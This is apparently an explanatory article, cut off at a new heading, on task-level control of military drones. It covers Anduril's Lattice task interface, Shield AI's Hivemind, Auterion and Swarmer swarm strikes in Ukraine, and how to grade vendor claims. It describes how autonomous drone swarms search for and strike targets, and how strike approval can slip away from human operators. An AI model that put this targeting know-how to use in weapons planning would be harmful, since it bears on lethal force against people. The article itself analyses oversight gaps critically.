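# Task-level control in fielded military autonomy software and drone swarm products

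## Piloting a vehicle and assigning it a task

In task-level control, the operator of uncrewed vehicles states the job, the place and the limits, and software works out how the vehicles move. In piloting, the older method, a person watches one vehicle's camera feed and steers it from moment to moment. The main products sold to armed forces for task-level control are Lattice, from the American arms maker Anduril; Hivemind, from the American company Shield AI; Nemyx, from the US-German company Auterion; and software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. The vehicles are mostly aircraft, many of them small and cheap. Most of the evidence from combat comes from the war in Ukraine.

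A task here is one order to one vehicle or a group, with an objective, a place or target, limits, and a status that the operator can track. For example, "Search this wood until dark and stay north of the road" is a task, while a steering command such as "Turn left" is not.

### Four ways of commanding a drone

One mission illustrates the differences. Russian soldiers occupy a trench somewhere in a stretch of ground, and a Ukrainian crew has one reconnaissance drone and two bombers to find and hit it. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) reports that the bombers are large quadcopters that can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench line.

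When a pilot steers by hand, the onboard software does little more than keep the aircraft level and turn stick movements into motor speeds. The pilot decides everything else, from the route to the moment of attack. The drone must receive control signals and send back live video without interruption for the whole flight. Three pilots therefore fly the three drones. One pilot searches the ground until someone watching the video recognises a position with soldiers in it. A commander approves the strike, and the bomber pilots agree who attacks first.

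With waypoints, the operator marks points on a map and software flies the aircraft from one to the next, so the pilot doesn't have to fly the transit. Very little data has to cross the link on the way, provided the drone knows where it is. Jamming can prevent it from using satellite navigation, and manufacturers have found substitutes. *Ukranian Drones*, an unsigned article posted online by January 2026, describes Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering that fixes each drone's position by comparing when radio signals from several known points arrive.

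The pilot uses the full link again at the target. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian bomber unit, assigns up to five bombers to one pilot, who connects to each for a few minutes to line up its strike, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. This saves the pilot a lot of time because the targets are 35 to 60 kilometres away, more than 25 minutes' flight in each direction. With this method, one pilot could send both bombers to the trench on staggered routes and take over each one only for its bombing run. But the routes are fixed, so if the soldiers have moved to another trench, a person has to draw a new route.

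An operator who gives a single vehicle a task also leaves the route planning to its software. *One Operator, Many Platforms*, Richard Drake's 2026 guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, gives sample orders such as "orbit and search this area" and "investigate this track". The operator sets the objective and the limits, and the software plans a search pattern, flies it, changes it if the battery runs low, and reports the result. The link carries short orders to the vehicle and status messages and pictures back, so a brief interruption need not end the mission. The method also suits large aircraft. In February 2026, an operator at a ground console sent mission-level commands for more than four hours to a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics developed for the US Air Force, according to a company statement reported by Military Embedded Systems.

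At the trench, the operator tells the reconnaissance drone which area to search, looks at the pictures, and orders a bomber to strike the position they show. Software picks the route and the release point. The second bomber needs its own order, and the operator has to coordinate the two attacks.

Assigning one task to the whole group removes that last piece of work. Ukrainian units fly the trench mission this way with Swarmer's software. *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, gives the fullest account. A Ukrainian officer whose unit uses the software told the newspaper that the operator gives the drones a zone to search and the command to engage. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the drones decide among themselves when to drop bombs and which of them will do it. DeepLearning.AI's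 *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones* reports that this decision depends on each bomber's distance from the target, remaining battery and remaining bombs. The attacks continue until the drones recognise that they have destroyed the target or the operator aborts. Drones that exchange information and redistribute work in this way form a swarm. The officer said that one such mission takes three people, compared with nine without the software.

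The operator and the drones now need to exchange less data, but the drones have to exchange data with one another. That traffic is harder for the enemy to disrupt because the drones fly close together. The network can still fail without enemy interference, and the officer said that at one stage the drones overloaded it by exchanging too much information.

| Decision in the trench mission | Steering by hand | Waypoints | Task to one vehicle | Task to the group |
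|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which ground to search | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Route to the trench | Person, in flight | Person, in advance | Software | Software |
| Recognising the target | Person | Person | Person | Software marks it |
| Permission to strike | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Which bomber attacks first | Person | Person | Person | Software |
| Moment of release | Person | Person | Software | Software |
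| Whether to attack again | Person | Person | Person | Software, unless the operator aborts |

Only the last column is based on accounts of combat; the others show how the same mission would run under the other methods. The accounts differ on when the person gives permission. The officer's description fits an order that is given before anyone has seen the trench and takes effect once a drone spots it. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, cited by Ukrainska Pravda, says the order to attack comes after the drones have located the target. In DeepLearning.AI's version, the operator chooses from targets marked in the reconnaissance video. Kupriienko's version lets a person look at this particular trench before bombs fall on it, whereas in the officer's, the person may have approved only a kind of target within an area.

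### Functions that can change hands separately

The amount of delegation varies within a product, because the work divides into functions that different companies build and sell. A product therefore doesn't sit at a single point on the table's scale, which runs from less delegation to more.

Flight autonomy keeps one aircraft flying safely and covers takeoff, waypoints and landing. Mission autonomy decides how one or more vehicles carry out a task by choosing routes, assigning roles and replanning when a plan fails. An aircraft with only flight autonomy can land itself but cannot carry out an order to search. The US Air Force buys the two separately for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that are to fly alongside crewed fighters. A colonel in charge of the software architecture called the approach "mission autonomy sold separately" (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft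 autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). Anduril and General Atomics make the aircraft and have to integrate both kinds of software (Mobility Engineering, *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*). RTX Collins and Shield AI supply the mission autonomy (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*).

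A battle-management platform merges sensor reports into one picture and assigns sensors, vehicles and weapons to what the picture shows. Lattice does this, among other things. Ukraine's Delta system provides such a picture by showing enemy locations, equipment and movements on a digital map that almost every unit commander can open on a phone or tablet, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. None of this requires a drone that flies itself, because a commander can spot a vehicle on the shared map and send a manually piloted drone after it.

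Strike authorization is the human act of permitting force. It may cover one target, a list of targets, or a kind of target within an area, and it does not depend on whether a person or software flies the vehicle. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. By this definition, a drone that takes off, crosses the front and returns without a pilot is not an autonomous weapon if a person chose what it hit, but a drone that a pilot flew by hand for 20 kilometres could be one if software then picked the target.

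Software may fly only part of an attack drone's mission, as two Ukrainian examples show. NORDA Dynamics sells a small module called Underdog that provides terminal guidance, which steers the drone toward a selected target during the last part of the approach. The pilot flies by hand until the target is in view, then places a cursor on it and hands control to the software. By summer 2025 the software could take over from 2,000 metres out, according to *Ukranian Drones*. Lasar's Group instead uses software for the long transit and a pilot for the strike. Both could fairly call their drones autonomous, though they automate almost entirely different parts of the flight and both leave target selection to a person.

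Officials also use the word loosely. CSIS found that Ukraine has no legal definition of autonomy and that its military uses "autonomous" more or less interchangeably with "unmanned". CSIS judged that autonomy had not yet appeared on the battlefield under the stricter American definition, which requires a system to reach its goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. It based that judgment on evidence from 2024 and early 2025, before the first public accounts of Swarmer's missions.

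### Why armies want fewer pilots per drone

Piloting is still the normal method in Ukraine. The typical weapon is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera. In December 2025, *Auterion demonstrates a multi-manufacturer drone strike under real conditions* (Biggs, 2025) reported that lone operators still flew most of these drones one by one. Nine months later, *Why Drone Producers Should Invest in Training Operators* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) found that humans still conducted most drone operations and that this was changing only gradually. Having one pilot per drone limits the pace of a defence. More than 20 minutes often pass between launch and final approach, and when Russian soldiers infiltrate in large numbers, some escape before the next drone arrives.

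Pilots are also hard to find and slow to train. An analyst with Typhoon, a drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, said in C4ISRNET's *Of fiber optics and FPVs* (2025) that a newcomer needs at least three months to reach beginner level, partly because FPV pilots must be able to repair their aircraft in the field. *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026) reports that recruits do 51 days of basic military training and that new drone pilots at one army centre then spend five weeks on their first course. That adds up to about twelve weeks before they specialise, which is close to the analyst's estimate.

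Results vary widely with the pilot's skill. The Typhoon analyst put the success rate of the best FPV pilots at 70 to 80 per cent, of middling ones at 40 to 50, and of beginners at as little as 20. Kryzhanivska reports that experienced operators routinely fly missions of 15 to 25 kilometres, while a novice may struggle to cover a few. Matlack and Gill's interviewees commonly credited the pilot with up to 80 per cent of a mission's success. That figure is a rule of thumb among people who train pilots and build drones, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the spread in the analyst's figures.

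Jamming widens the skill gap. The analyst explained that Russian units try to work out who is flying before they switch on their jammers, so a pilot may beat them by hitting the target on the first pass but probably won't on a second. In The Irish Times' *Ukrainians and foreigners train for drone warfare at Kyiv's Killhouse academy* (2025), the head of a course at Killhouse Academy, a Ukrainian military drone school, described three remedies: frequencies that the Russians are not jamming, control through a fibre-optic cable, and software that lets the drone find and strike the target itself.

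Cable defeats jamming, but it ties up a pilot just as radio does, and artillery, wind or another drone can cut it. The Typhoon analyst thought cable-guided drones could succeed at most 40 to 50 per cent of the time. Onboard software is the only one of the three remedies that also reduces the demand on pilots. Near the occupied village of Borysivka in 2025, Russian jammers stopped two ordinary attack drones on their way to some warehouses. A different crew made the third attempt with a Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The pilot and navigator checked the building against a map and locked the drone onto it. The drone lost its connection during the dive but still hit the wall.

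CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, raised the share of successful strikes from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80, and that soldiers could learn to use it in a day or less. Compared with the Typhoon figures, this suggests that the software brings a beginner to about the level of an expert. However, neither set of figures comes from a controlled count, and CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces accept a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target. *Ukranian Drones* cites technicians in Ukrainian units who said that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than weapons in skilled human hands. The gain also comes from navigation and terminal guidance, so it does not directly support the larger claim that one person can assign a search or an attack to several drones at once.

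If that larger claim holds, the number of drones in use would no longer depend on the number of pilots, but each drone would cost more. Sine Engineering's chief executive estimated that an FPV drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, against about $700 for a night-flying FPV drone with a pilot and automatic target capture, Euromaidan Press reported. His company argues that one automated drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions, which would more than cover the difference in price if it proved true in use.

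### Grading a claim

How credible such ratios are depends on who has seen the product work, and where. Claims about these products fall into five grades of evidence. The lowest, announced, means that a company says it has a capability or will supply one. Demonstrated means that the product did the thing in a test or exercise. Delivered means that a customer has received the product, however well it works. The two highest grades are for combat use. The lower of these applies when only the vendor vouches for the use, and the higher when somebody else reports it. Each claim is graded separately, since one press release can contain claims of several grades.

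In an example reported by Auterion (2026), a single operator commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets with live warheads at Camp Blanding, Florida, on 13 January 2026. The operator assigned objectives and authorized the strikes, while the software handled navigation, formation, spacing between aircraft and terminal guidance. Auterion concluded that swarm tactics are "operational, not theoretical".

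The strike itself is graded "demonstrated" because members of the US armed services watched it and the Pentagon published a video. The test does not support a grade of "operational". The targets were inflatable tanks, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a Bloomberg report from August. Auterion called the setting contested, but its statement describes no jamming or defences. In April, the company was still planning to supply Ukraine with drones able to run its swarm software and expected the first deliveries within months, according to *Auterion Airlogix JV's UAVs for Ukraine to include swarming capability* (Rozouvan, 2026), so the swarm was only "announced" for Ukraine at that point. In August, Bloomberg's reporter found that drones with Auterion's technology were acting autonomously there, but one at a time.

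Other Auterion claims go further, to delivery and combat use. In its January statement, the company says it has shipped more than 30,000 of its Skynode strike kits to Ukraine, so the kits count as delivered, by the company's own figures. Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg that drones with its technology had made 6,000 autonomous strikes there. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces said they were unable to comment, so the claim of combat use still rests on the vendor's account. Neither number is evidence that one operator can strike three targets at once, because the drones counted attacked individually.

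Swarmer's trench missions receive the highest grade because both the company and an officer who uses the software have described them. The officer is anonymous, however, and spoke for a unit that had chosen the product.

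## How Anduril's Lattice turns an order into a tracked task

Anduril publishes documentation for companies that want to connect their vehicles and sensors to Lattice. It lists the fields in a task and the messages that pass between the operator and the vehicle. The documentation describes how the product is designed to work, but it doesn't show that an aircraft has ever completed a search under jamming.

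### The shared picture

Lattice keeps a record, called an entity, of each thing that matters to an operator. According to Anduril's *Entities overview*, every entity needs an identifier, an expiry time, a flag that marks it as live, and the name of the software that supplied it. Position, health and other details may be missing at any moment. For example, a radar may locate an object before anyone has identified it. Developers therefore have to write programs that can work without these details.

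Assets are vehicles, cameras, radars and other equipment that somebody controls and that may accept tasks. Tracks are things that sensors have detected but friendly forces do not control, such as an aircraft on radar or a person on camera. Geo-entities are points, lines and areas on the map, such as an airfield or a zone for drones to operate in. In the trench mission, the three Ukrainian drones would be assets, the stretch of ground to search would be a geo-entity, and the soldiers would become a track once a camera detected them.

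A vehicle's software has to keep renewing its record, because Lattice deletes the entity when the record expires. In the sample code in Anduril's *Integrate an agent*, a drone publishes a new record every five seconds, and each record expires after a minute. With these settings, a drone disappears from the map about a minute after its last update, whether it has crashed or only lost its radio link. Developers can choose a different expiry time, up to 30 days. A long expiry time keeps a drone on the map through a break in communications, but it also keeps a destroyed drone there.

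### What a task contains

A task is a separate record that can refer to entities. Anduril's *Tasks overview* lists five required parts: a plain-language description, a machine-readable specification of the objective and parameters, a version, the name of the task's creator, and the name of whoever last updated it. The recipient can be a vehicle, a group of vehicles, a computer service, or a person.

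The specification contains the order itself, and its fields depend on the type of task. Anduril's *Integrate with Lattice Tasking*, an older, undated guide, describes 19 types. An Investigate task names an object or a point and can set the speed, the distance to keep from it and when the order expires. A Loiter task adds a choice of circle, racetrack or figure of eight. A Strike task names a target and the payloads to use on it, with settings for the time of impact, the direction and angle of approach, and the lowest and highest release altitudes.

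Some of these task types leave the vehicle very little to decide. A Transit task is a list of waypoints, and a Gimbal Zoom task sets a camera's field of view. An Area Search task gives an objective and limits but no route, so it is task-level control in the full sense. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully say that its drone accepts tasks from Lattice even if the drone can only fly from waypoint to waypoint, so a buyer needs to know which task types it accepts.

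Manufacturers can also write their own task types. The examples in Anduril's *Define a task* range from an order with no parameters, which only switches a sensor on, to a survey with a target, minimum and maximum altitudes, and limits on airspeed. Whoever orders the survey also chooses whether the aircraft flies a grid, an orbit or a sector search, a decision that another manufacturer might leave to the aircraft.

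Each company publishes its definitions in a shared library, Anduril's *Lattice Schema Registry*, and remains responsible for them. The library blocks changes that would break existing connections, so a company can add a field but cannot rename or remove one. This lets different products exchange orders reliably, but two manufacturers may still offer different settings for a search task and carry it out differently.

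### From the operator's screen to the vehicle

Before an operator can give a vehicle a task, the vehicle's software has to publish a catalogue of the task types it accepts. Lattice offers only those types for that vehicle. The operator selects the vehicle on screen, picks a task type, fills in the objective and presses the "Execute Task" button.

Other software can create a task in the same way, without anyone pressing a button. In either case, the task must name a specific recipient, according to Anduril's *CreateTask*. A person or another program must therefore have already chosen the vehicle or team. The published interface delivers the order but does not work out which drone is best placed to carry it out.

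A service called Task Manager then sends the task over a connection that the vehicle's software holds open. The software can report each stage of its response:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sent | Lattice has sent the task and has no receipt yet |
| Machine receipt | Some system on the vehicle has responded |
| Acknowledged | The system that will carry out the task has responded |
| Will comply | The vehicle's software intends to carry out the task |
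| Executing | The vehicle has started |
| Done, OK | The vehicle's software reports success |
| Done, not OK | The task has ended in refusal, cancellation or failure |

The distinction between the second and third stages helps locate a fault. If a task stops at "machine receipt", the radio link works but the system that should carry out the order hasn't responded.

However, a vehicle doesn't have to report every stage. Anduril's older *Lifecycle* page calls the model "intentionally flexible". The sample code in the current guide reports "executing" as soon as a task arrives, before the program has checked whether the vehicle can do the job. Anduril advises developers to check first and to reject a task whose parameters exceed the vehicle's capabilities. An operator who sees "executing" can't tell from the word alone whether the drone's software checked that the battery had enough charge for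 the search.

A drone can also miss an order entirely if its connection drops unnoticed, because Task Manager doesn't wait for an acknowledgement when it sends a task. Lattice can send a regular signal called a heartbeat, and the vehicle's software can reconnect when one fails to arrive. One of the two connection methods sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds by default, while the other sends them only if the developer turns them on.

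If no acknowledgement comes back, Task Manager can mark the task as timed out, according to the error codes in an older edition of Anduril's *GetTask*. The operator then knows that either the order or the reply did not get through.

These precautions reflect the general advice to developers in Anduril's *Principles* to assume that the network will sometimes be unavailable. During an interruption, the operator's and the vehicle's records of a task may differ. Lattice can display either one. By default, it shows Task Manager's version, according to the current edition of Anduril's *GetTask*, so the status the operator sees may be out of date.

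### Cancelling or replacing an order

If an operator asks to cancel a task that Lattice has not yet sent to the vehicle, Lattice cancels it at once. After sending the task, Lattice passes the request to the vehicle, and the vehicle's software accepts or refuses it, as Anduril's *Command agents and operate on tasks* explains. If the software refuses, the task keeps its current status and the operator sees an error, such as the guide's example, "Task is already active, and cannot be cancelled."

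The older *Lifecycle* page required the vehicle to stop immediately when it received a cancellation request. There are good reasons to let a vehicle refuse, since an aircraft in the last seconds of a landing may be safer if it continues, and one that has already dropped a bomb can't recall it. But this makes cancelling a task in Lattice only a request, so if an army wants an abort command that always works while the link is up, the manufacturer has to build it into the vehicle.

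The operator can also ask the vehicle to complete a task early, for instance when the operator has already learned enough from its pictures. Anduril's *ListenAsAgent* lists three requests that a vehicle can receive: execute, cancel and complete. To replace an order, the operator cancels the old task and creates a new one, because there is no separate request for replacement. A finished task cannot return to an active status, so a second attempt also needs a new task.

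To change a plan, the vehicle's software must therefore accept first the cancellation of the old order and then the new order. If it rejects the cancellation, the operator may have two orders outstanding for the same drone. Lattice can leave scheduling to vehicles that are able to manage it, in which case the vehicle's software decides what to do first.

A change to the map may not reach the vehicle. A task can include copies of the entities it refers to, such as the target or a forbidden zone, and Lattice does not update those copies during the mission. If friendly troops move into the northern end of a search area and the operator redraws the forbidden zone around them, the drone will avoid the redrawn zone only if its software requests current data from Lattice.

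### Three aircraft search a wood

In this hypothetical example, an operator wants three aircraft, A, B and C, to search a wood until dark while staying north of a road. The fields and messages come from Anduril's documentation.

All three aircraft have published their positions and a task catalogue that includes Area Search. The operator draws the wood on the map as the objective and marks the ground south of the road as a keep-out zone. The operator can also add earlier information, such as where a patrol saw soldiers the day before, and list A, B and C as participants. The older Area Search format has no field for "until dark", but the current interface accepts scheduling constraints on any task, so the time limit could go there.

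The operator assigns the task to the three aircraft as a team. Lattice gives a team its own identifier, so software has to respond for the team, and it may run on one of the aircraft or on a ground computer. This software acknowledges the order, reports that it will comply and divides the wood into three strips. The task doesn't specify how to divide the wood, so one developer might give each aircraft an equal area, while another might send two aircraft to where the patrol saw soldiers.

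The status changes to "executing", and the task lists A, B and C as the aircraft working on it. Halfway through the search, B hits a tree and stops publishing its record. When its last record expires, Lattice deletes B from the shared picture. The search is still marked "executing" because the team's software has not reported a different status. The timeout doesn't apply, since it covers only a task that nobody has acknowledged.

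The team's software determines what happens next, and programs that all use the interface correctly could respond differently. A good program detects that B is silent, divides the rest of B's strip between A and C, and reports that two aircraft are now at work. A cautious one may report that the task has failed and leave the next step to the operator. A poor one may let A and C finish their own strips and then report success, even though part of the wood is unsearched.

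If the software doesn't adjust, the operator has to notice that B's icon has vanished and work out which ground B hadn't covered. The operator can then cancel the search and order a new one with A and C, or let A and C finish and then send one of them to search the ground B missed.

The operator could instead have given each aircraft its own strip of the wood as a separate task, with all three tasks linked to a parent task. The loss would then be easier to locate, because B's task would still be open after the other two had ended. But a request to cancel B's task would go to B, which could no longer respond. A person or a planning program would also have to divide the wood at the start and reassign B's strip after the loss.

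| Stage of the search | What the published interface provides | What the aircraft's or team's software has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the order | Fields for the objective, participants and zones | Declare that it accepts area searches |
| Accepting it | Messages for receipt, agreement and refusal | Check range, battery and sensors |
| Dividing the wood | A list of participants | Assign ground and plan routes |
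| Respecting the road | A keep-out zone | Keep each aircraft outside it |
| Losing B | Removal of B's record when it expires | Notice the loss and reassign the strip |
| Changing the order | Requests to cancel or complete, and a new task | Accept or refuse each request |
| Finishing | Two final statuses and a field for results | Judge whether the search succeeded |

### What a completed task proves

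The vehicle's software determines when to report success. Some task types include a measurable standard for this. A Map task can require a minimum image quality on NIIRS, a scale for rating how much detail an analyst can make out in an image. A task to improve a track can end when the track reaches a set quality. The older Area Search format has no comparable setting for, for example, the share of ground to cover or the probability of finding a person who is there.

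Aircraft A and C could therefore fly over the whole wood with cameras that cannot see through the leaves, find nobody and report success. The report would correctly show that they had flown the search, but a commander would be wrong to conclude from it that the wood was empty. The task has fields for progress and results, which could include a map of the ground covered, but the manufacturer has to decide what to put in them and how honestly to account for poor visibility.

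One remedy is to have a different vehicle check the result. The older guide treats battle damage assessment as a separate task from Strike, so a second drone can look at a target after the first has reported success. This takes another aircraft and more time, but the assessment no longer comes from the software that carried out the attack.

Developers can practise on simulated vehicles in an Anduril test environment. A successful test there shows that a program can receive a task, read it and report its status, but it doesn't measure the quality of the search. A task on a live screen is also limited evidence of what Lattice did, because Lattice can record orders that another system delivers and manages.

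Dividing the wood and covering for B are jobs for mission autonomy software. Anduril launched Lattice for Mission Autonomy for this purpose in May 2023. In November 2024, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, chose it for Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap uncrewed vehicles quickly. The launch and the selection are both graded "announced". They show that Anduril was offering the software and that the Pentagon wanted it, but only a trial or a mission could show a team losing an aircraft and still finishing its search.

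### Directing defences against drones

Lattice also uses the same records for battle management. When a radar detects an approaching drone, the radar's software publishes a track. A camera may publish another track for the same drone, and Lattice's fusion engine can match the two so that the operator doesn't see two attackers. The radar and the camera are also assets, so the operator can, for example, order the camera to identify the object and the radar to improve the track. A weapon can receive a task through the same interface if its maker has connected it.

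Lattice lets equipment from different manufacturers share one picture of the battlefield and one way of receiving orders. The US Army has selected it for Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver (IBCS-M), its programme for directing defences against drones, and the software took part in Flytrap 5.0, a counter-drone exercise in Lithuania. If Lattice joined sensors and weapons in that exercise, this would be stronger evidence that it can connect equipment than of how many attacking drones the defence can stop.

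The public interface does not specify who must approve an engagement. Every task records its creator, which can be a person or a computer service, and can also name someone on whose behalf the creator acted. The older Strike task has fields for the target, payload and approach, but none for approval. An investigator could therefore learn which account ordered a strike without learning whether anyone had looked at the target first. An army that requires a human decision has to enforce that requirement through the program that creates strike tasks, user permissions, or its rules for the crew.

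## How Shield AI's Hivemind carries out an order on board

Lattice's task interface delivers an order and leaves the flying to software on the vehicle. Shield AI sells software of this kind, called Hivemind. The company calls it an AI pilot because it makes decisions that a person at the controls would otherwise make. According to Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind*, it runs on more than 30 platforms, from small drones to fighter-sized jets. Most public information about how it works comes from the company.

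### From an order to the controls

Shield AI's *The defining capability of intelligent machines* divides the control of uncrewed vehicles into three layers:

| Layer | What it does | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy management | Allocates many vehicles across an operation | Command centre or battle-management system |
| Mission autonomy | Directs how each vehicle and its payload carry out a task | On the vehicle |
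| Platform autonomy | Controls the vehicle safely, monitors its health, avoids terrain and obstacles | On the vehicle |

Hivemind belongs to the middle layer. It turns an order such as "guard this point" into waypoints or into headings, speeds and altitudes. The bottom layer, also called flight autonomy, uses those to run the engine and move the control surfaces.

The middle layer works in a cycle. Perception software estimates where the aircraft is, how it is moving and what is around it. Fortune (2025) lists infrared cameras, radar, signals intelligence and satellites among the software's data sources, so an aircraft that loses satellite signals must rely on the others. Planning software then compares the resulting model of the surroundings with the objective and chooses the next action. The cycle repeats hundreds of times per second, according to *Delivering Hivemind*, an article on the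 company's blog (Burtness, 2023).

Shield AI's *The ultimate autonomy catalog* distinguishes task planning, behaviour planning and motion planning. If two aircraft had to guard two points, task planning would assign each one a point. Behaviour planning would choose between staying on patrol and turning toward an intruder, and motion planning would find a path the aircraft can physically fly.

Shield AI sells this perception and planning software under the name Pilot. Its *Hivemind Enterprise* page, for customers who want to build their own version, lists three other parts. EdgeOS is the environment in which Pilot runs on the aircraft's computer. Forge is a set of tools for designing and testing the software on the ground. Commander connects the aircraft to the customer's existing command system, so an army can keep any shared map and task screen it already has.

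### What the crew settles before take-off

Long before a mission, engineers tune Hivemind to the aircraft's speed, acceleration and turning patterns, because a jet can't use a path that suits a quadcopter. They also define in advance a configuration that sets which programs EdgeOS will run, which makes the computer's behaviour easier to predict and test, as Shield AI (2025) explains. In ROS, a widely used framework for robot software, programs can start and stop while the robot is working. New versions of Pilot reach the vehicle as containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

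The crew sets each mission's objectives in Commander's planning tool, which Shield AI's *Tools that keep human intent at the center of autonomous execution* describes. The crew also sets boundaries. Hivemind has flown with keep-out zones, like the one south of the road in the search of the wood, and with keep-in zones, which the aircraft must not leave.

The crew also needs a rule for what the aircraft does if it loses its link. An unarmed aircraft can finish searching the wood and bring its pictures home. An attack drone whose operator hasn't yet approved a target could circle until contact returns, or fly back, but if it went on to strike, it would do so without the operator's decision. Shield AI advertises missions with "no GNSS, no comms, no human input required" (GNSS is satellite navigation). That is a reasonable promise for a search, but a person remains in charge of a strike only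 if they gave permission before the link failed. Shield AI's page on Commander mentions objectives and live adjustments but no settings for a lost link.

### Changing the route in flight

In its press releases, Shield AI contrasts Hivemind with autopilots that only follow preplanned routes. If an air-defence radar switches on beside the route, an autopilot with fixed waypoints keeps flying into the radar's range unless a person notices, draws a detour and transmits it. Hivemind can plan the detour itself once it has the radar's position, either from the aircraft's own sensors or from a message.

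Hivemind may still rely on an ordinary autopilot. In August 2025, it flew a small radio-controlled aircraft by planning waypoints, headings, speeds and altitudes for ArduPilot, a common open-source autopilot, according to Logan (2025), in *Resilient Shield*. This differs from ordinary waypoint flying mainly because software writes the route and can rewrite it during the flight.

The operator can also change the mission. Commander shows the mission's progress and accepts adjustments, and Burtness wrote that Hivemind's platforms "always allow humans to re-task the systems". But re-tasking requires a working link, so during an interruption the aircraft has to follow the last order it received.

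Shield AI and a partner, Level 5 Autonomy Labs, are developing a runtime assurance layer in case Hivemind chooses a dangerous path. This separate program sits between Hivemind and the flight controls, checks each command, and takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground or another aircraft.

Logan, an engineering director at Shield AI, describes three rounds of tests in 2025. In June, the ground-collision program flew on a Cessna 170 light aircraft and gave "Pull Up" alerts when it detected simulated terrain. In August, Hivemind planned a path into a simulated hill and the program intervened. In November, on another light aircraft, the team added a program to avoid other traffic and tested four kinds of encounter, including head-on and overtaking. They also placed the aircraft between terrain and traffic on its right, and it escaped with a climbing left turn.

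Logan doesn't report how many runs the team flew or how often the layer reacted late or without cause. The layer also guards against only one kind of mistake. It could stop a drone from flying into a hillside, but it wouldn't detect that the drone was searching the wrong valley.

### Flying without a link and flying as a team

Shield AI's main product page, *Hivemind*, lists operation under jamming alongside "coordinated multi-agent teaming and swarming." These abilities have different requirements, though a buyer could easily mistake them for one.

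An aircraft that flies alone without satellite signals or a radio link needs a good estimate of its position and a plan that is already on board. A team also needs its members to communicate with each other, even when the satellite signals and the link to the operator are gone. If jamming cuts the links between the aircraft as well, each can carry on with its share of the job but can't get information about what has happened to the others. In the search of the wood, A and C would get no report that B had hit a tree, however good the planning software was.

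The evidence for the first ability comes from individual aircraft. ASDNews (2025) reported Shield AI's September 2025 announcement that Hivemind had flown a DT25, an Airbus target drone, at Andøya in Norway, where it tracked another aircraft in both permissive and degraded conditions. The company also says Hivemind pilots one-way attack drones in Ukraine without satellite navigation or communications. It quotes a Ukrainian operator of its V-BAT reconnaissance drone about flights deep into Russian-held territory.

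Neither of those statements about Ukraine describes drones sharing a task there. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones to Receive Shield AI's Cutting-Edge Hivemind Autonomy System* reports that Shield AI is working with a Ukrainian manufacturer to install Hivemind on local drones. The article describes groups of drones that distribute tasks and act as one swarm, but at that point this was a product feature that nobody had reported from the front, so for Ukraine it counts as announced.

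### Replacing simulated teammates with real ones

In February 2025, Hivemind carried out simple orders on the MQ-20 Avenger, an uncrewed jet from General Atomics. It held a heading, speed and altitude, flew to a point, and stayed out of a zone. The software received these orders through a command line (Shield AI, 2025). In June, in Shield AI's first tests of teamwork on a large jet, the Avenger flew with its digital twin, a simulated copy of itself.

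According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* (2025), the pair closed to one nautical mile, one behind the other, and kept that formation while steering around no-fly zones. They then patrolled on opposite sides of a circuit, which lets one aircraft face the threat while the other flies away from it. The MQ-20 limited Hivemind's control over speed, so the software had to bring the two together by shaping their flight paths. However, a simulated teammate is easier to work with than a real one, because its radio doesn't fade and it doesn't burn more fuel than expected unless a programmer builds those problems into the simulation.

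The BQM-177A is a fast drone that the US Navy uses as an aerial target. Janes reported that Shield AI flew two of them at Point Mugu, California, on 5 August 2025, one to demonstrate new flight-control software and the other to add some autonomous behaviours. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) describes a demonstration on 11 December 2025, in which two real BQM-177As flew under Hivemind in a scenario with a simulated F/A-18 fighter and two simulated adversaries. The F/A-18 acted as mission lead and directed the drones to defend set patrol positions. When the adversaries tried to enter those areas, the drones manoeuvred in response.

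This was task-level control, since the lead gave the drones places to defend rather than a route. But a simulated intruder doesn't show up on a real radar, so the drones must have received its position as data from the simulation. The test therefore covered how the drones decided where to fly, but not how they would find an enemy.

A Navy official called the flight the first time that the service had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the visual range of the remote-control operator. Here, "beyond visual range" means that the operator couldn't see the drone, whereas in air combat it means that the opponents are too far apart to see each other.

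Neither the Navy's account nor Shield AI (2026) gives the number of runs, the length of the flights or how often an adversary got through. Neither reports whether anyone cut the link to see what the drones would do, or whether one drone ever took over the other's position, which would have been the clearest sign that the two were sharing the task rather than doing the same job side by side.

### Hornets and a relay aircraft over Oklahoma

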